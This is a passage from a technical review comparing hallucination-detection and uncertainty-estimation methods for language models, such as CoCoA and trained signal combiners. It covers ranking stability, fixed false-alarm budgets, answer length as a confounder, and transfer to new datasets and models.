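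These intervals hold the answers and their labels fixed, so they understate how much a ranking can change when a model answers again. In a second run with GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers generated new answers to the text questions and applied the same methods. On Financial Summaries, TopK fell from 0.610 (interval 0.51 to 0.70) to 0.309, far below chance. On AA Omni Finance, Stacked fell from 0.746 to 0.634. Stacked led on AA Omni Finance and SQuAD in both runs, as did CoCoA on AmbigQA, but the leader changed on HotpotQA and Financial Summaries.

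TopK is especially vulnerable to this. Pawar and colleagues report that its measure of variation between samples produces extreme outliers, which also affect the features that Gated and Stacked learn from.

### Results at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC covers every threshold, but a company with a few human reviewers has to choose one. A false-alarm budget of 5% means the system may flag at most 5% of hallucination-free answers. The researchers measured how many hallucinated answers each method caught at budgets from 1% to 15%.

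At budgets of 1% to 3%, TopK did best on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on AA Omni Finance and SQuAD, and Gated on the cheques. At higher budgets, CoCoA did best on AmbigQA, and the best method also changed on HotpotQA and the cheques. Stacked remained best on AA Omni Finance and SQuAD. Raising the budget from 5% to 15% caught many more hallucinations on AA Omni Finance, SQuAD and the cheques, but few more on Financial Summaries or Long-Text QA.

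The smallest false-alarm budgets are too strict for datasets of this size. The researchers measured the catch rate separately in each fifth of the data, which contains at most 40 questions. Even if all 40 answers were free of hallucinations, one false alarm would give a rate of 2.5%. A 1% budget therefore allows no false alarms, and the result depends on the most suspicious-looking correct answer in each part. On Long-Text QA, each part has only six questions, so even a 15% budget allows none, unless the calculation interpolates between thresholds. That probably explains why a larger budget hardly helped there.

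Fixing the false-alarm rate also reduces the practical advantage of methods that need no training labels. TopK and CoCoA can rank answers without labels, but someone has to grade a representative set of answers to find the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%.

### CoCoA in other groups' tests

The team that developed Gated and Stacked also tested them, but several other groups have tested CoCoA, which multiplies a likelihood signal by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared CoCoA with three single signals on answers by Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using about 500 questions per dataset, or 310 for SQuAD. The table shows AUROC, and for verbalized confidence it gives the best of three versions. The researchers reported no consistency results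 for two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Verbalized confidence | Sequence probability | Consistency | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.673 | not reported | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.746 | 0.836 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.838 | not reported | 0.786 |

CoCoA ranked first on two datasets, tied for first on one and came second on the fourth. Its average AUROC was 0.790, slightly lower than the 0.797 for sequence probability, which needs no extra computation. CoCoA drew ten samples per question, while the consistency signal used five. Its 0.8-point lead on SQuAD is also unreliable, because only about 34 answers there were wrong, and changing the rank of one wrong answer can move the AUROC by up to 3 points.

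Hobelsberger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall, largely because of its calibration. Its ECE was the lowest on SQuAD (0.062) and GSM8K (0.081), although other methods did better on BoolQ and TriviaQA. To convert uncertainty into confidence, they capped the highest 2% of scores in each dataset and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The confidence of one answer therefore depends on the other answers in the dataset, and a few extreme scores can shift all the rest. A low ECE calculated this way is weak evidence that the scores can be used as probabilities.

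*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on four datasets with three older open models, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. The datasets covered short factual answers, long texts, questions about things that do not exist, and answers based on supplied documents. The version of CoCoA that uses sequence probability was one of two estimators with the best balance between a high average AUROC and a stable rank across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The other was claim-conditioned probability, a likelihood signal that ignores alternative tokens that would leave the meaning unchanged.

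Sequence probability alone had an average AUROC similar to or higher than CoCoA's, but its rank varied more. CoCoA's benefit in these tests was therefore more predictable performance. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so they ordered many answers similarly, even though CoCoA also needs samples and a model to compare them.

In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, CoCoA was the best of the 19 signals in three settings, all with Gemini models, but a trained combiner beat it each time. Their version of CoCoA multiplies two signals, length-normalised sequence probability and cosine similarity. In the 20 settings with short answers, CoCoA's AUROC, rounded to two decimals, was higher than that of the better of these two signals in nine, the same in five and lower in six. The average gain was 0.7 points. It was 1.6 points for the Gemini models and slightly negative for the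 GPT models.

On AmbigQA, by contrast, Pawar and colleagues found that CoCoA outperformed all 12 other methods for each of the four models. It beat the best single signal by 1.5 to 6.1 points, again measured by pooled AUROC.

### Why CoCoA's results differ

The small gains in the four later studies are roughly in line with CoCoA's original results for question answering. In its designers' tests, CoCoA gained only 1 to 3 points of PRR in question answering. Its largest gains, about 10 points, were in translation, which none of the later studies tested.

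In question answering, CoCoA's performance depends on whether both of the signals it multiplies are useful for the task. On AmbigQA with GPT-5.1, Von Neumann entropy scored 0.725, TopK scored 0.682, and CoCoA scored higher than both, at 0.740. On AA Omni Finance, the same two signals scored 0.533 and 0.767, and CoCoA reached only 0.608, while Stacked, which can learn to discount a weak signal, scored 0.799. One wrong answer in AA Omni Finance gave the right day and month but the year 2021 instead of 2022. Answers that differ only in the year have almost the same embedding, so multiplying a good likelihood signal by their dissimilarity adds mostly noise.

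CoCoA's lead on AmbigQA may also depend on the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 for all the main results. When Pawar and colleagues varied it, the average score of the Stacked versions on AmbigQA ranged from 0.461 at 1.2 to 0.700 at 0.5, which is above CoCoA's 0.667 with GPT-4.1-mini at 1.0. They did not test CoCoA at other temperatures, so its score could also have improved.

The same explanation fits the differences between models in Chauhan and colleagues' tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on BigMath, CoCoA's two component signals had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.76, and CoCoA's was 0.82. For GPT-4o, sequence probability was the better component on all five short-answer datasets, and CoCoA's AUROC was always within 1 point of sequence probability's.

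The choice of formula may add to this effect. Chauhan and colleagues multiply confidences and rescale cosine similarity from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so similarities of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.8 and 0.95. The likelihood signal varies more than this, so it has most of the influence on the ranking. Pawar and colleagues multiply uncertainties instead, so the same two similarities become dissimilarities of 0.4 and 0.1, a fourfold difference.

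A method's rank also depends on which other methods a study tests, so it can rank first in one study and far lower in another without performing any worse. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested neither P(True) nor a trained combiner, and Pawar and colleagues left out P(True) and verbalized confidence. In Chauhan and colleagues' mathematics tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) scored 0.86 on both datasets, while CoCoA scored 0.77 and 0.68.

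### Answer length as a baseline

Agnimo and colleagues also tested a baseline that needs no model, the number of tokens in the answer. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, in which human annotators marked every passage that the documents did not support. For Llama-2-13B, the token count predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any uncertainty estimator. The next best signal, which uses the model's attention, scored 0.69.

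Length predicts errors here partly because of how the dataset defines them. A single unsupported passage makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, and longer answers have more chances to contain one. Among the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's answers, 27% contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. If every sentence independently had the same 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of 3-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would contain an error.

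A hybrid that seems to detect uncertainty may largely be measuring answer length. To check this, the researchers sorted the answers into five groups of similar length and tested the signals within each. Token count fell almost to chance, with average AUROC values between 0.54 and 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups for Mistral, but near or below chance for both Llama models. On RAGTruth, sequence probability therefore gives a formula such as CoCoA a useful signal for Mistral and almost none for Llama once length is held constant.

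Length also accounts for some of the clearest gain in Pawar and colleagues' results, where Stacked beat the best single signal by 20 points on SQuAD with GPT-4.1-mini. SQuAD answers are short phrases copied from a passage, and longer answers are more likely to be wrong. Length was the strongest feature there, which the researchers warn may reflect the task's format rather than hallucination in general. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because Gated scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on the same answers without using it directly. Some of Gated's features, such as the change in entropy between the start and end of an answer, may still vary with length.

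A comparison of CoCoA's two versions on SQuAD supports the same conclusion. The version that uses total sequence probability, which falls as an answer gets longer, scored 1 to 5 points higher for all four models than the version that divides by length.

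## Tests on datasets and models the combiner was not trained on

In most experiments so far, researchers fitted a combiner on some answers to a set of questions and tested it on other answers to the same set. Training and deployment conditions rarely match this closely, because users ask new kinds of questions and companies replace their models.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other datasets. The model could decline to answer, and they measured how many questions it answered while keeping 80% of its answers correct. Using only its own probabilities to decide when to answer, the model answered 48% of the questions. They then trained a calibrator, an early form of trained combiner, on several features, including the model's highest probabilities and the lengths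 of the passage and the answer. The calibrator's training data mixed SQuAD with a second dataset that was not in the test, so it had seen the model fail on unfamiliar questions, unlike a combiner fitted on a single dataset. With the calibrator, the model answered 56% of the questions.

### Why learned weights may not transfer

A trained combiner's weights suit the strengths and within-class correlations of the signals in its training data, and they stay the same even if these properties change on a new dataset or model.

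The signals' strengths can change a lot between datasets. In tests by Chauhan and colleagues with Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 on OpenR1-Math and 0.64 on SimpleQA, while semantic entropy had 0.58 on OpenR1-Math and 0.82 on SimpleQA. The table shows the normal model's results for these values, assuming the signals are independent within each class.

| Score | OpenR1-Math | SimpleQA |
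|---|---|---|
| Better single signal | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Best weights for OpenR1-Math | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Best weights for SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Equal weights | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A combiner fitted on the mathematics problems would put most of its weight on P(True), so on SimpleQA it would do 12 points worse than semantic entropy alone. Equal weights never do best, but they fall short by much less. Real combiners would probably fall short by less too, because they use up to 19 signals, some of which work on both datasets.

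A change in the correlation between signals can do as much damage. In the earlier example of a weak signal with a negative weight, the pair had an AUROC of 0.859 when the within-class correlation was 0.9. If that correlation disappears in new data, the same weights subtract useful information and the AUROC falls to 0.649, well below that of the stronger signal alone.

### Transfer between similar datasets

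Chauhan and colleagues paired datasets within four domains: OpenR1-Math with BigMath, HotpotQA with SimpleQA, the paragraphs about rivers with those about mushrooms, and two sets of programming problems. They trained each combiner on 70% of one dataset and tested it on 30% of the other. For code, they tested only one direction because one of the sets is small. This gave seven directions for each of four models, or 28 settings.

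The transferred combiner beat the best single signal in 23 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was no lower than that of a combiner trained on the target dataset in 13 settings, and at most 3 points lower in the others. The paper reports an average drop of 2 points, but given these figures, the average over all 28 settings can be at most about 1.6 points.

The table shows the three losses.

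| Target dataset | Model | Transferred combiner | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Programming problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In the first two settings, even a combiner trained on the target dataset failed to beat the best single signal, so only the loss on code is new. That loss may be noise, because the tests are small. The target set has 442 problems, about 133 of them in each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of all the programming problems. If it did equally well on this set, each test contains about 12 errors, and a single error can move the AUROC by up to 8 points.

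The comparison probably understates the combiners' practical benefit in one way, because the baseline is again the best single signal on the test answers. A team without labels for the target dataset would have to choose its signal using the old dataset. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best single signal on HotpotQA is cosine similarity between answers, at 0.82. It scores 0.79 on SimpleQA, 3 points below the best signal there. The combiners also had a similar advantage, since the paper again reports the best of the four.

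The same signals also tend to be useful on both datasets in a pair. For GPT-4o, length-normalised sequence probability scored 0.84 on BigMath and 0.81 on OpenR1-Math, while P(True) scored 0.68 and 0.64. Weights learned on either dataset should therefore work well on the other. The long texts about rivers and mushrooms are even more alike, because they come from the same prompt with a different subject filled in.

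Transferring the combiner from rivers to mushrooms did not lower its score for any model, but transferring it from mushrooms to rivers lowered the score by up to 3 points. This may be because the rivers set provides about 11,000 claims for training and the mushrooms set only about 1,900, which may be too few for a random forest.

These results measure how well the combiner ranks answers, not how well calibrated its probabilities are. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of questions correctly on HotpotQA but only 31% on SimpleQA. Suppose an answer has signal values that are equally common among right and wrong answers on both datasets. A combiner trained and well calibrated on HotpotQA would estimate a 93% chance that the answer is correct, even on SimpleQA, where the true chance is 31%. Even if the ranking transferred perfectly, a team would need new labels to correct the probabilities or choose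 a threshold.

Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between models, such as from GPT-4o to Gemini. They warn that both could cause much larger losses. Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a separate classifier for each dataset. They consider this limitation minor in practice because most applications have a specific target task, but users of a deployed system may start asking about something else.

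### Internal signals on unfamiliar questions

Liu and colleagues combined four internal signals of Qwen3.5-9B in a detector, which they trained on questions that require several facts. Without retraining the detector, they then tested it on PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, three datasets of simpler questions. They also did not use these datasets to select the encoders.

The selection kept three encoders in each setting, and together the three use every signal. All six use the hidden state. In the closed-book setting, one also uses the residual stream, another attention, and the third both token probabilities and attention. With passages, one also uses token probabilities and attention, another token probabilities and the residual stream, and the third, a closed-book encoder, attention.

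The table shows AUROC on the familiar test questions and the three new datasets. The last row in each setting gives the best of 23 earlier detectors, chosen separately for each column.

| Setting | Detector | Familiar | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Hidden state alone | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| | Other three signals | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
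| | Selected combination | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| | Best earlier detector | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.921 |
| With passages | Hidden state alone | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| | Other three signals | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.854 | 0.891 |
| | Selected combination | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| | Best earlier detector | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.895 |

The combination's AUROC rises on some new datasets and falls on others. On Natural Questions, it is 2.5 points lower than on familiar questions in the closed-book setting and 3.6 points lower with passages. On PopQA, it is higher in both settings. Part of this variation arises because errors are harder to detect in some datasets than in others. Measuring the effect of the shift itself would require a detector trained on the new datasets for comparison.

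The combiner and the hidden-state detector scored the same answers, so the gain from combining signals can be compared across datasets. In the closed-book setting, the gain was 0.7 points on familiar questions and 2.1 on Natural Questions (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2). When the model was given passages, the gain was 0.5 points on familiar questions, 1.6 on Natural Questions and 1.9 on TriviaQA. On PopQA, it was below 1 point in both settings, with intervals that reach zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining signals helps most where a single signal is least reliable.

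However, the selected combination also contains three networks that read the hidden state, while the baseline contains one. Averaging several networks often improves predictions on unfamiliar data even when they all use the same input. Comparing the combination with a baseline of three hidden-state encoders would show how much of the gain comes from the extra signals.

Signals that need no training were competitive with the combination in the closed-book setting. The combination scored 3.4 points above the best earlier detector on familiar questions, but the differences on PopQA and Natural Questions were within the margin of error. On TriviaQA, it scored 4.6 points below a version of semantic entropy, which needs extra samples but no labelled answers. Qwen answered 71% of these questions correctly, so agreement between its samples was a strong signal.

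When questions came with passages, the combination led by 2.5 to 4.8 points on the new datasets. Liu and colleagues also replaced the supplied passages with ones that a search system found in Wikipedia. On 3,000 questions from all six datasets, their detector scored 0.891 without retraining, compared with 0.852 for the strongest earlier detector.

The attention signal, which favours answers that appear word for word in the passages, became less reliable on the new datasets, but the encoder still relied on it. When the signal changed an encoder's prediction, the change was right 67% of the time on Natural Questions and 61% on TriviaQA, compared with 81% on familiar questions. On Natural Questions, the passages lowered Qwen's accuracy from 43% to 33%, and 45% of its wrong answers appeared in the passages.

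A more flexible model can also depend more on patterns specific to the training data. With passages, the 110-million-parameter text classifier fell from 0.900 on familiar questions to 0.620 on Natural Questions, while a logistic regression on word frequencies fell only from 0.901 to 0.819.

### When single signals change rank

In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) compared 12 single signals on answers by an older model, Llama-2-7b-chat. The familiar data were two reading datasets, CoQA and bAbIQA. The unfamiliar dataset, ALCUNA, contains questions about invented entities that cannot have appeared in the model's training data. The table shows PRR for four of the signals, with correctness graded by a Gemma model or by people. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal representation lies from the centre of a reference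 set.

| Signal | Grader | CoQA | bAbIQA | ALCUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Gemma | 0.280 | 0.418 | −0.368 |
| | People | 0.155 | 0.575 | 0.512 |
| Mean token entropy | Gemma | 0.419 | 0.092 | −0.131 |
| | People | 0.168 | 0.424 | 0.711 |
| Semantic entropy | Gemma | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| | People | 0.180 | 0.534 | 0.647 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Gemma | −0.139 | 0.352 | 0.414 |
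| | People | −0.012 | 0.317 | 0.334 |

With Gemma's grades, sequence probability was the best of the 12 signals on bAbIQA and the worst on ALCUNA, while Mahalanobis distance was last on CoQA and first on ALCUNA. A combiner that learned from bAbIQA to give sequence probability a high weight would rank the ALCUNA answers badly. Semantic entropy scored nearly the same on all three datasets.

With human grades, mean token entropy was the best signal on ALCUNA instead of one of the worst, and Mahalanobis distance was among the weakest. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on Gemma because its grades seemed close to those of human graders, but the ALCUNA results show that the choice of grader can reverse a ranking. The ranks change between datasets with either grader, so a combiner trained on some datasets may still do poorly on others. It is much less certain which signals work well on unfamiliar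 questions, especially with only one model and one unfamiliar dataset.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained estimators on 10,000 questions from ten datasets in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning, then tested them on six other datasets in the same fields. The answers came from six open reasoning models. A network that uses several token-probability statistics for each part of the reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.603 for the models' stated confidence, which required no training.

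Two other estimators in the benchmark combine different types of signal. Both are two-stage methods, and the best method in that group scored 0.651, so neither appears to have beaten the best estimator overall, a text classifier that reads the full reasoning and scored 0.672. The low scores do not measure how much the change of dataset lowered performance, because reasoning traces may be hard to judge even on familiar data.

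### Moving a combiner to another model

Changing the model can change how strong the signals are, even on the same questions. The table compares three signals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using results from Chauhan and colleagues. The entailment signal is the average probability that the answer and each sample imply each other.

| Signal | Model | BigMath | OpenR1-Math | DROP | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
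|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | Gemini | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| P(True) | Gemini | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Entailment | Gemini | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The two models differ by an average of 14 points for sequence probability, 9 for P(True) and 4 for entailment. Under the normal model with independent signals, a combiner of sequence probability and P(True) fitted to Gemini's OpenR1-Math answers would score 0.72 on GPT-4o's answers, 9 points below sequence probability alone. A combiner that uses only the text of the samples would probably transfer better.

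Consistency signals are not always stable either. When Liu and colleagues repeated their study on Gemma 4 E4B, most sampling-based signals fell to chance or below, while attention signals became stronger. For two thirds of the questions, all the samples had the same meaning, and many of them repeated the same refusal or wrong answer. The researchers retrained every encoder for Gemma, so the experiment shows that their procedure works on a second model, but it doesn't show whether a trained detector works on a different model without retraining.

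The only direct evidence found for using a combiner on models it was not trained on comes from *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024). It trains a logistic regression on features that require no access to a model's internal states, using four question-answering datasets, two summarisation datasets and six models. Many of the most important features were the same for different models on the same dataset. A classifier trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers to the same dataset, which suggests that a single classifier could serve several models. The test kept the dataset fixed, and none of the six models, which include Llama-2-13b-chat, Mistral 7B and BART-large, is from the GPT or Gemini families.
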